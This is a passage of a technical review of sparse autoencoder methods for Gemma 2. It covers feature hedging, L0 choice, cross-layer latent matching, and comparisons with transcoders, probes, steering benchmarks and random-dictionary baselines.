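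*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this effect and describes it in artificial data and in real models. In one artificial case, the second feature accompanied the first 20 percent of the time, as in the medicine example, and the trained latent leaned towards the second feature by about the same amount. Hedging needs only a correlation between features, not a hierarchy. The latent for one feature contained a negative amount of the other when the two tended to exclude each other, and was correct when they were independent.

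One test of hedging, in which latents mix in parts of features the dictionary is missing, added 64 latents to a trained SAE on Gemma 2 2B and trained it further. A copy without the new latents was trained on the same data for comparison. If the old latents were hedging, their decoder directions should lose some of the mixed-in content as the new latents learn it. The hedging score is how far the old directions shift along the new ones, beyond what random directions would show. At layer 12, with widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was most severe at 4,096 latents and below. It fell steeply as width increased but never reached zero. The layer made little difference. Even Gemma Scope's 16k dictionaries are wider than the range where hedging was most severe.

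Narrowing the dictionary therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. A latent misses fewer of the cases where it should fire, but its direction is more mixed with other features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found the same trade-off, less absorption but more hedging, in Matryoshka SAEs, whose inner levels are in effect very narrow dictionaries. If someone uses Chanin's Matryoshka dictionaries to recheck a Gemma Scope finding at a layer other than 12, a small change in a latent's direction may reflect the type of SAE and not a fault in the original finding.

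### What happens when L0 is wrong

A dictionary with enough latents for every feature can still blend features together if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial data from five features, of which two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the correlated feature. When the correlations were negative, they picked up a negative component.

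The reason is again reconstruction. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were active on average. With L0 limited to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. When an SAE can't activate a latent for every feature present, it reconstructs better if each active latent also includes part of the features that usually occur with its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that below the true L0 the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so training will move away from it. A plot of reconstruction against sparsity, the usual way to compare SAEs, can therefore rank a wrong dictionary above the right one.

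Setting L0 too high also caused blending, but less than setting it too low. Many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, while all were affected at 5. An SAE that started training with L0 too high recovered the true features when L0 was gradually lowered to the right value, but one that started too low did not recover them.

Nobody knows the true L0 for real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy, the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that share components of the same features have higher cosines, and in the artificial data the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B they found decoder patterns like those in the artificial experiments, and the L0 that the method selects coincided with the best performance on sparse probing. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

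That conclusion is plausible for SAEs as a whole, but it doesn't give a single correct L0 for rechecking a finding. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope did best at an L0 between 25 and 100, depending on the layer, and those for rare letters did best at the lowest values available. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise between their metrics. The SAEs trained on artificial data had exactly as many latents as there were features, while a real dictionary almost certainly has fewer latents than features, so some hedging would remain even at the best L0.

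### Why unequal L0 confuses a comparison of widths

Width and L0 affect many of the same properties, so a comparison that changes both can hide an effect or exaggerate it. Suppose a researcher finds her medicine latent in Neuronpedia's 16k dictionary for layer 12 (L0 82) and then looks for it in the 1M dictionary (L0 107). The extra width should give the latent more gaps, and the higher L0 should give it fewer. If she sees no change, the two effects may have canceled out. If the 1M dictionary had an L0 of 20 instead, both changes should add gaps, and she might attribute them all to width when some come from the lower L0.

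Differences in L0 are a minor problem when comparing sensitivity across widths, because average sensitivity at a given width varied by only about 0.02 across L0 values, while the difference between the 65k and 1M widths was about 0.07. They are a serious problem for the first-letter latents, whose precision and recall changed a great deal with L0.

Matching L0 exactly would help but wouldn't make the dictionaries equivalent. With an L0 of 82, the average latent fires on 0.5 percent of tokens at 16k and 0.008 percent at 1M. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs across a range of L0 values, from 20 to 200, and the same approach works for a single finding. Gemma Scope has several 1M dictionaries at layer 12, so the researcher can use one with a lower L0 than her original and one with a higher L0. If the latent has the same gap in both, sparsity is an unlikely cause, but the 16k and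 1M dictionaries still differ in training data.

### What to expect from a recheck at another width

In the simplest case, the researcher's medicine latent may split into several when she moves from the 16k dictionary to the 65k one. No single latent then separates her prompts as well as the original did, but two or three together do. She can test for this as in the first-letter study, by adding latents to a classifier one at a time and looking for a jump in F1. If F1 jumps, the direction claim still holds, but for an intervention she needs to change all of these latents together.

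A gap in a latent's coverage is harder to notice, because the 65k dictionary may have a latent with almost the same decoder direction, an accurate label and convincing examples. In the worked example, the absorbed medicine latent has a decoder cosine of 1 with the original and an activation similarity of $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89, so it would pass most matching rules even though it misses every text about surgery. Researchers can check for this by listing the medical prompts on which the latent doesn't fire and seeing which latents fire there instead. If one of those carries part of the medicine direction, the model still represents the concept, and removing only the general latent will understate how much the model depends on the concept.

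Sometimes a latent found in the wider dictionary has no counterpart in the narrower one. If the best cosine at 16k is well below 0.4, and the 16k reconstruction is worse specifically on the texts where the latent fires, the narrow dictionary probably lacks the concept. The failed recheck is then little evidence about the model itself. Similarly, a researcher who searched only the 16k dictionary and found no latent for deception, for example, could not conclude that Gemma 2 has no representation of it.

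## Does a finding made at one layer hold at others?

A finding can hold at layer 10 and fail at layer 20 without being unstable, because the model's activations differ between layers. Retraining a dictionary, widening it or changing its L0 leaves those activations unchanged, so if a finding disappears, the cause lies in the dictionary or the measurement. Each layer of Gemma 2 adds content to the residual stream and can cancel what earlier layers added. A medicine latent may be missing at layer 2 because the model has not yet combined the words of a sentence into a topic. The first-letter absorption tests had to stop at layer 17 because the model then moves the spelling information to another position.

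Each layer has its own dictionary, so comparing layers also means comparing dictionaries. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) lists the 16k dictionaries that Neuronpedia uses for the 2B model, and their sparsity varies. L0 is 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68 at layers 0 to 5, stays between 68 and 83 through layer 24, and rises to 116 at layer 25. Reappearance rates also vary by layer. At 16k, Gerasimov and colleagues found fewer stable latents at layer 12 than at layers 7 and 18.

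### Is it the model or the dictionary?

Suppose the researcher measures how well the best single latent separates her medical prompts at every layer of the 2B model, using the 16k Gemma Scope dictionaries. Accuracy rises until layer 10 and then stays level, except for a dip at layer 15. She can repeat the measurement with dictionaries from a different training recipe, such as Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs, which cover 25 of the 26 layers. If the rise reappears but the dip does not, the rise probably reflects Gemma 2 itself, and the dip probably comes from a fault in the layer 15 dictionary. The 65k Gemma Scope dictionaries would provide a weaker check, because they started from the same random seed as the 16k ones and were trained on the same kind of text.

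Two smooth curves can look alike by chance. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a control for a similar problem, and it would also work here. The control shifts one curve along the layers, wrapping the end around to the start, and recomputes the agreement for every possible shift. This keeps each curve smooth but destroys the alignment between them. With 25 layers, the lowest possible p-value is 1/25, or 0.04. The control doesn't help when both curves rise with depth, because any shift breaks the rise and so lowers the agreement. In that case, subtracting the trend first would show whether the remaining bumps fall at the same layers.

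A profile that reappears could still come from something all SAEs share, such as poorer reconstruction at certain depths. A classifier trained on the whole activation at each layer would help rule that out.

### Following one latent from layer to layer

All the residual stream dictionaries for one model describe vectors in the same space, so decoder directions from different layers are comparable. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) matched latents between neighboring layers of the 2B model by decoder direction, using a low cosine threshold of 0.3. They found no match in layer 1 for 82.8 percent of layer 0 latents, and none in layer 2 for 51.9 percent of layer 1 latents. Between later pairs of layers, fewer than 5 percent had no match. So the residual stream changes a lot between layers 0 and 2, and after that most directions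 have at least a rough match in the next layer.

Small changes between adjacent layers still add up. If each latent has a cosine of 0.9 with its successor in the next layer, and the changes are in unrelated directions, the cosine between latents five layers apart is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. That is below the usual 0.7 threshold, even though every adjacent pair passes it.

Balagansky and colleagues matched whole dictionaries one-to-one, without running any text through the model. Activations grow larger with depth, but Gemma Scope's decoder directions have a fixed length, so the difference in scale shows up in the thresholds. They therefore multiply each decoder direction by its latent's threshold $\theta_i$ (and divide the encoder weights by it, which leaves the dictionary's output unchanged). Using the decoder alone, which worked about as well as using all the weights, the best pairing $\pi$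 between two layers minimizes

$$\sum_i \|\theta_i\mathbf{d}_i - \theta'_{\pi(i)}\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\|^2$$

Every latent appears exactly once, so the squared lengths have the same total for any pairing. Minimizing the sum is therefore the same as maximizing $\sum_i \theta_i\,\theta'_{\pi(i)}\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})$, which gives the most weight to latents with high thresholds.

To judge the matches, Balagansky and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare the Neuronpedia labels of matched latents, about 1,600 times per experiment. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. When they matched latents forward from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. From layer 10 on, they could skip a layer by passing its latents' activations to their matches in the next layer,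 with little damage to the model's predictions.

Balagansky and colleagues attribute the failure in early layers mainly to the jumps in L0 rather than to Gemma 2 itself. When they replaced the default dictionaries with ones of more similar L0, the matched latents reconstructed the next layer noticeably better. In a separate test on layers 20 and 21, reconstruction was best at an L0 of about 70. The jumps in L0 can't be the full explanation, because the default L0 values are already nearly level from layer 5 onwards. Poor labels may account for some of the rest. Matched latents in early layers fired together more often than one would expect from the label comparison, and early latents may respond to mixtures of things that a short label describes badly.

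### Where a latent comes from

One-to-one matching can't show whether a latent came from the previous layer or is new. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) compares each residual stream latent with the dictionaries for the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's MLP output and its attention output. If the only close match is in the previous residual stream, the model probably carried the feature over. If it is in the MLP or attention output, the feature is probably new at this layer. Close matches in both the previous residual stream and one of these outputs suggest that the layer modified an existing feature. Repeating the comparison backwards through the layers gives a flow graph, which shows where the latent's direction came from.

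They applied this to the 16k dictionaries of the 2B model and trained their own dictionaries for the attention output, because Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries describe a vector in a different space. On 1,000 samples of web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code, they recorded which of a latent's three matches were active on the same token as the latent. The layers fell into three rough bands by origin. In layers 0 to 5, many latents had no active match. The mix of origins was fairly steady in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, more and more latents came only from the previous residual stream. New latents from the MLP were most common around layer 18.

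Laptev and colleagues also removed a latent's closest match from the activation at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether the latent stopped firing. It stopped much more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed one chosen at random from the five closest. Some of that effect occurs simply because removing something from the residual stream also removes it from the next layer's input.

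Matching by direction misses many causal links, though. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for cases where a residual stream latent and an MLP latent together predict a latent after the MLP. They removed the MLP latent and counted a strong effect if the target latent's activation changed by at least two standard deviations. In Pythia 160M, they found 38,125 strong effects between layers 7 and 8. In 88.0 percent of them, neither earlier latent reached a cosine of 0.7 with the target. The figure was 53.6 percent for Gemma 3 4B, where they tested only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates. But when the MLP latent in Pythia did have a cosine of at least 0.7 with its target, removing it had a strong effect in 70 percent of cases. If Gemma 2 behaves similarly, a close match is decent evidence of a link between layers,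 but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that there is no link.

Some of the apparent change between layers may also come from training each dictionary separately. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained each layer's latents to predict those of the next layer. Across eight language models, neighboring layers corresponded more closely with these dictionaries than with comparable ones trained without this objective.

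### Single-token latents at every depth

Cho and colleagues studied latents that respond to a single word and its variants, because it is easy to tell when two dictionaries have a latent for the same word. They compared Gemma Scope with Chanin's dictionaries at almost every layer of the 2B model, in a test similar to the two-dictionary one described above.

Their figures for how common these latents are need careful interpretation, because the selection method limits them to about 1 percent of any layer at most, or 164 latents in a 16k dictionary. For the causal experiments, they identified single-token latents by comparing each latent's decoder direction with the model's token embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input. The best match had to have a cosine of at least 0.2 and beat the second best by a wide margin. They set the margin separately for each layer so that only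 the top 1 percent of latents passed.

This limit explains most of the results in Cho and colleagues' comparison of eight SAE architectures at layer 12. Six of the eight 16k dictionaries, including Gemma Scope's, had between 0.92 and 0.99 percent single-token latents. Cho and colleagues conclude that the share hardly depends on the activation function, but these six are all near the limit. The other two, Gated at 0.38 percent and P-Anneal at 0.42 percent, are more informative because fewer of their candidates pointed clearly at one token.

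The same limit undermines a contrast with GPT-2, where 91 percent of single-token latents are in layer 0, while in the 2B model with Gemma Scope no layer has more than 6 percent of them. The GPT-2 latents were identified with a different detector, based on which tokens activate a latent most. The 2B count uses a cutoff set separately for each layer, which spreads latents over the layers almost by design. Even with that cutoff, the two sets of dictionaries for the 2B model disagree about where these latents are most common. Gemma Scope has the most at layers 1 to 3, with about 150 per layer, and Chanin's set has the most at layers 6 to 9, with about 320 per layer. Because the distribution across layers differs between the two sets, it is poor evidence about Gemma 2 itself.

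The causal results are more consistent across layers. Cho and colleagues subtracted a latent's contribution wherever it fired and measured the change in its token's logit, the model's raw score for that token before it computes probabilities. They compared this change with the effect of removing other latents of similar strength.

| Dictionaries for the 2B model | Layers with a significant effect | Mean logit change, first quarter of layers | Mean logit change, last quarter of layers |
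|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Chanin's | 24 of 25 | −0.006 | −0.182 |

Both sets show a much larger effect late in the model, so the rise with depth is probably real. The effect also tends to grow with depth in the 9B model, though less evenly. It averages about −0.2 at layers 0 and 1, stays within about 0.04 of zero from layer 2 to layer 16, and reaches −0.62 at layer 39. Although some of these means are large, most latents have little effect. The median change over all layers of the 2B model with Gemma Scope is only −0.0024.

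With Gemma Scope, removing a latent in the first quarter of layers disturbed later layers about seven times as much in total as removing one in the last quarter. With Chanin's set, the ratio was 16. But a latent in the first quarter has, on average, nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. If the total is a plain sum over those layers, that difference alone could explain the Gemma Scope result.

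The size of the effect depended on the dictionary even for the same token. Cho and colleagues paired 627 latents by token and layer across the two sets, about three quarters of them from Gemma 2 2B and the rest from Gemma 3 1B. In layers 0 to 18, removing the latent from Chanin's set lowered the token's rank among possible outputs by 324 places on average, compared with 112 for Gemma Scope. The effects converged in later layers. In the 2B model, removing a latent from either set disturbed nearly the same number of later layers for 93 percent of code and mathematics tokens, but for only 29 percent of function words.

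L0 can have a similar effect. In TopK dictionaries for layer 1 of the 2B model, the mean logit change shrank from −0.152 with 25 active latents to −0.036 with 100, although JumpReLU dictionaries showed no such trend. Comparing effect sizes across layers therefore requires dictionaries with similar L0, at least with TopK.

Cho and colleagues also tested Llama Scope, a set of dictionaries for Llama models, and the results contrasted sharply. After they removed a token's latent, the token nearly always kept roughly its original rank at the same layer. They did not test Llama Scope's recipe on Gemma, so this difference could come from the model as much as from the dictionaries.

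### Why added width helps more at some layers

Zaher and colleagues measured reconstruction error for 844 Gemma Scope residual stream dictionaries, at all 68 layers of the 2B and 9B models. At a fixed L0, they describe the error as a function of width $M$:

$$L(M) = A\,M^{-\alpha} + B$$

A larger $\alpha$ means that error falls faster as the dictionary gets wider, and $B$ is the error that remains at any width. Most layers have only two widths, too few to estimate $B$, so the first fits use $B = 0$ at every layer. At an L0 of 50, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.23 to 0.12 across layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model. Quadrupling the width from 16k to 65k cuts the error by 27 percent when $\alpha$ is 0.23 but by only 15 percent when it is 0.12. At layers 0 and 1 of the 9B model, the wider dictionary reconstructed worse than the narrower one.

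Their explanation is geometric. If the activations at a layer lie near a curved surface, a sum of a few fixed directions can only approximate it, much as flat tiles approximate a dome. When they predicted each layer's $\alpha$ from a fit to the other layers, one measure of curvature explained 98 percent of the variance in the 2B model and 87 percent in the 9B. Curvature also changes with depth, so it might have predicted $\alpha$ only because it tracks layer number. To check this, they left out whole blocks of neighboring layers and found that geometry predicted $\alpha$ there better than any curve based on depth alone.

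Zaher and colleagues could also estimate the floor at layers 5, 12 and 19, where more widths are available. With the floor included, $\alpha$ was nearly the same at all three layers (0.38 to 0.40), so most of the earlier difference came from a higher floor at the more curved layers. They then trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces to separate the effects of two properties that go together in Gemma 2, curvature and the number of dimensions in which the surface extends. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast error fell with width, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width.

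The artificial surfaces also help with a weakness of the Gemma Scope data, which is that the wider dictionaries were trained on more tokens. This probably distorts the values of $\alpha$, but it is less likely to explain the differences between layers, because the token counts followed the same schedule at every layer. The floor is weaker evidence because it was estimated at only three layers per model.

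These results are about reconstruction error, not individual latents, but they affect how to interpret a recheck at another width. If a 16k dictionary has no latent for a concept, a 65k dictionary is less likely to have one at a layer where the extra latents barely reduce the error. Failing to find the concept again at such a layer is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

### What can a study of one layer claim?

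A study of layer 12 alone can show that a latent or direction carries medical content at that layer, and that steering along it there changes the output. Showing where in the model the content first appears, where it is strongest or whether it is absent from other layers requires measurements at many layers and preferably a second set of dictionaries. The same is true of claims about the layer profile of entity-recognition latents.

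Picking the best layer after testing them all inflates its measured accuracy, just as picking the best of many latents does. If all 26 layers were equally good and each accuracy had an independent standard error of 4 percentage points, the best would look about 8 points better than it is. Using the same prompts at every layer makes the errors more similar, which reduces the inflation.

Checking the neighboring layers takes little work and catches some accidents of training. A latent that first appears at layer 12 has no match at layer 11, but it should normally have one at layer 13, because the residual stream carries its direction forward unless the next layer cancels it. If no latent at layer 13 has a similar direction or similar activations on the same prompts, the layer 12 latent may well be a quirk of that layer's dictionary.

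A failed intervention at one layer is weak evidence about the rest of the model. Unlearning scores in SAEBench were near zero at the last layers tested in both models. Laptev and colleagues suppressed an advanced physics theme in the 2B model's writing more effectively by weakening related latents across several layers than by changing only their initial set. If removing a medicine latent at layer 12 has no effect, other layers may still supply the content, so the researcher should also try removing its matches in nearby layers before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

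## Do transcoders, probes and other methods agree with the sparse autoencoders?

Rechecking a finding with another SAE, of any width or at any layer, still relies on the assumption that a sparse sum of learned directions describes the activation well. If that assumption fails in a way common to all SAEs, no such recheck will reveal the failure. Other methods can reveal it, but they measure different things, so their results can differ from an SAE's even when the finding is true.

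### What each method measures

A transcoder for one of Gemma 2's MLPs takes the MLP's input $\mathbf{x}$ and predicts its output $\mathbf{y}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each transcoder latent describes a step of the MLP's computation by linking a pattern in the input to the MLP's resulting output, while an SAE trained on the MLP's output describes only that output.

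Suppose the model represents a patient's temperature along a direction $\mathbf{t}$, positive for high readings and negative for low ones. The MLP writes a direction $\mathbf{o}$, meaning "abnormal", in proportion to how far the reading is from normal on either side. An SAE trained on the MLP's output needs one latent, with decoder direction $\mathbf{o}$. A transcoder needs two, because a latent with one encoder direction and one threshold can't respond to both high and low readings. Both transcoder latents have the same decoder direction as the SAE latent, but a one-to-one assignment can pair only one of them with it. If high and low readings are equally common, each transcoder latent has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, with the SAE latent.

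The mismatch can be larger for findings from the residual stream, which also carries everything that earlier layers wrote. If layer 5 wrote the medical content, the layer 12 MLP may add nothing to it, and the layer 12 transcoder can then predict the MLP's output without a medicine latent. A missing transcoder latent is therefore poor evidence against a residual stream finding. A matching latent also shows that this MLP writes medical content and which inputs make it do so. But transcoders are also trained with a sparsity penalty, so they may well have the same gaps from absorption as SAEs.

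Dense directions can be computed without a dictionary. The simplest is the difference between the mean activations of two classes, $\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-$. A linear probe learns the weights that best separate the classes. Rerunning either method on the same prompts gives the same direction whatever the seed, because a difference of means involves no training and logistic regression with the usual regularization has a single best solution.

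The two directions can differ, though. Suppose two entries of the activation are $(c + n,\; n)$, where $c$ is 1 for medical text and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is unrelated variation. Subtracting the second entry from the first recovers $c$ exactly, so the best probe has weights $(1, -1)$. But medical text differs from other text only along $(1, 0)$. The cosine between the two directions is 0.71, and steering with the probe's weights would also change the second entry, which is unrelated to medicine. Jørgensen and Hansen point out in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that an SAE's encoder and decoder differ in the same way: the encoder detects a feature, while the decoder shows what the feature looks like in the activation. A decoder direction should therefore be compared with a difference of means, not with a probe's weights.

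A difference of means isn't fully independent of the SAE search either. If latent $i$ is active on all the prompts, the difference between its mean activations in the two classes is exactly $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\Delta}$, where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its encoder direction and $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ is the difference of means. Ranking latents by that difference favors those whose encoders point along $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$. A flaw in the prompts, such as a difference in length between the classes, will therefore bias both methods in the same way and make them agree.

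None of these readings shows that the model uses what they find. Patching can, because it replaces part of an activation with the value it has in another case and checks whether the output changes. To patch along a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1, one sets

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + (c - \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

where $c$ is now a value of $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ typical of the other class.

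### AxBench: detection and steering

SAEs did badly in the best-known comparison on Gemma 2, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). *AxBench* sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2B chat model and two in the 9B, from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. To test detection, it had each method distinguish texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to express a concept from texts that don't express it, including some that used the same words in another sense. To test steering, it had a language model judge score each output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

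The table shows averages over the four layers. The detection score is the AUC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
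| SAE latent, chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Most of the SAE's deficit in detection comes from the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and chose the latent that best separated the training texts, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Counting words works at least as well, which shows that the task is fairly easy, so we can't learn much from it about which method captures meaning.

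The probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latent, as would be expected if its weights partly serve to cancel unrelated variation. Choosing a latent for its detection score didn't improve steering. A latent also counts as a failure in this test if it reliably changes the output, but not in the way its label suggests. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result.

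Later work improved the SAE scores mainly by choosing latents differently. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, scored latents separately for how well they describe the input and how strongly they affect the output. In Gemma 2, most latents did not score high on both. After they filtered latents by output score, SAE steering beat the other activation-editing methods at layer 31 of the 9B model and reached 90.7 percent of the best method's score at layer 20. Filtering presumably removes concepts whose latents have little effect, so the result applies to latents that can steer, not to the average label.

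Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the latents' labels with the topic tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange. They ran the 9B chat model on posts from 11 forums and looked for latents that fire often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs and steered the model by clamping those latents. For several forums, the scores came close to the roughly 0.6 that AxBench reports for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but prompting was still better. The Gemma Scope dictionaries they used, at layers 17 and 32, must come from the base model, because the suite has no chat-model dictionaries at those layers. Steering worked about equally well with very sparse dictionaries (L0 of about 10) and less sparse ones.

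The LoRA score is not directly comparable with the latents' score because it comes from AxBench's own concepts, while the latents had to express tags such as "baseball". Prompting also scored higher on the tags than it had in AxBench, so the tags are probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

A method that picks a good single latent for steering also doesn't necessarily pick a good group. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that on Gemma 2 2B, adding more top-ranked latents didn't consistently improve steering for any of the tested selection methods.

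Prompting still beats SAE steering on AxBench, but whether SAE latents steer better than a difference of means depends on how one picks the latent. If the researcher steers with the latent that best detects medicine and nothing happens, that latent may respond to medical text without making the model produce it. Before giving up the behavior claim, she should try latents that strongly affect the output of medical words, as well as the difference of means.

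### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers work better on SAE latents than on raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, and used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each prompt. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose means differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained on the raw activations.

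To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data, then measured that method on test data. If SAE probes offer anything new, adding them to the choices should raise the test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with scarce or unbalanced data either. They did worse than plain logistic regression when the training data had wrong labels or the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

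A latent can pass the selection by accident. In one case, the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, and the test prompts were in a different language from the training prompts. The top eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and one labeled as responding to objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on the test prompts by 0.024.

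This study is a fair test of whether SAEs are useful for classification, and it found that they were not. It is weaker evidence about whether a particular latent is real, since a latent can represent a concept correctly and still add nothing to a classifier that already uses the whole activation. Among the SAEs, a higher L0 helped and width mattered little, which is consistent with Chanin's finding that the 16k and 65k dictionaries tied on the same tasks.

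Newer dictionaries have not changed the result much. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) trained an SAE that first transforms the activation with a learned linear map and then uses the same directions for detection and reconstruction. At layers 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, it beat Gemma Scope and other SAEs on SAEBench's probing tasks at every sparsity in the main comparison. On the 113 tasks, the gain was marginal, and a Matryoshka SAE matched the shaped SAE at layer 12 and beat it at layer 20.

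Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues write that improved SAEs have overcome the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues, a stronger claim than their own results support. They also report that SAEs beat dense activations on SAEBench, but their dense baseline uses only the best 1 to 32 of the activation's 2,304 entries, which makes it much easier to beat than a probe on the whole vector.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results on practical tasks in March 2025 and announced in the title that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both that update and the 113-task study, so the two aren't fully independent. The later groups discussed here didn't rerun the team's tests, and their results don't change its conclusion.

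### How well do random dictionaries score?

A method can also agree with an SAE for reasons unrelated to what the SAE learned. To measure this, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries in which one part stayed random or close to it. In one version, the decoder directions are random and fixed, so only the encoder learns. In another, the encoder directions are random and fixed, and only the thresholds and decoder learn. A softer version lets the decoder directions move but keeps their cosine similarity with their random starting directions at 0.8 or more.

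These results are for JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The probing columns give accuracy on SAEBench tasks. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one attribute of something, such as a city, without changing its other attributes.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
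|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.551 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.747 | 0.623 |

The labels were hardly more useful for distinguishing the dictionaries. For BatchTopK dictionaries, firing predictions based on the labels had an accuracy of 0.90 after full training and 0.88 when the decoder was kept near random. Even with a fixed random encoder, about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

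Korznikov and colleagues' tables show trained SAEs often outperforming their random baselines, although the researchers conclude that the two match. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of the best single latent, and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. At layer 19 of the 2B model, the best single latent scored 0.813 in the trained JumpReLU dictionary and at most 0.736 in a random one. Causal editing scores at that layer barely differed, ranging from 0.49 to 0.52 across all dictionaries.

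The softer control is also less random than it sounds. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector $\mathbf{r}$ can be written as

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$ and training is free to choose it. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a real feature of the model, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with it, far above chance. Good scores for this version show that a dictionary can do well with badly distorted directions, not that it can do well without learning any.

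The fixed versions are better controls, and they rule out some kinds of evidence. The accuracy of the best latent hardly depends on whether the decoder was learned (0.704 against 0.694), so it can't support a claim about a decoder direction. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will separate almost any two sets of prompts, even if their encoders are random. Neither a convincing label nor a moderately good editing score shows that training found a real unit. The editing test learns which latents to swap, so it can combine many poor ones.

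A dictionary can also reconstruct well without finding the true features. On artificial data with 3,200 features, some much rarer than others, four SAE types explained 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of which were among the most frequent, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

The researcher can run the same search on a random dictionary and report how much better her own latent does. Training one took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one GPU. For a pure detection claim, she could skip the training, draw 16,384 random encoder directions, and set each threshold so that the latent fires about as often as a real one. If the best random latent scores 0.70 at separating her prompts and her medicine latent scores 0.72, she has found very little. A fixed random decoder can't reproduce a latent's reappearance under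 a new seed, because each seed gives the decoder different directions.

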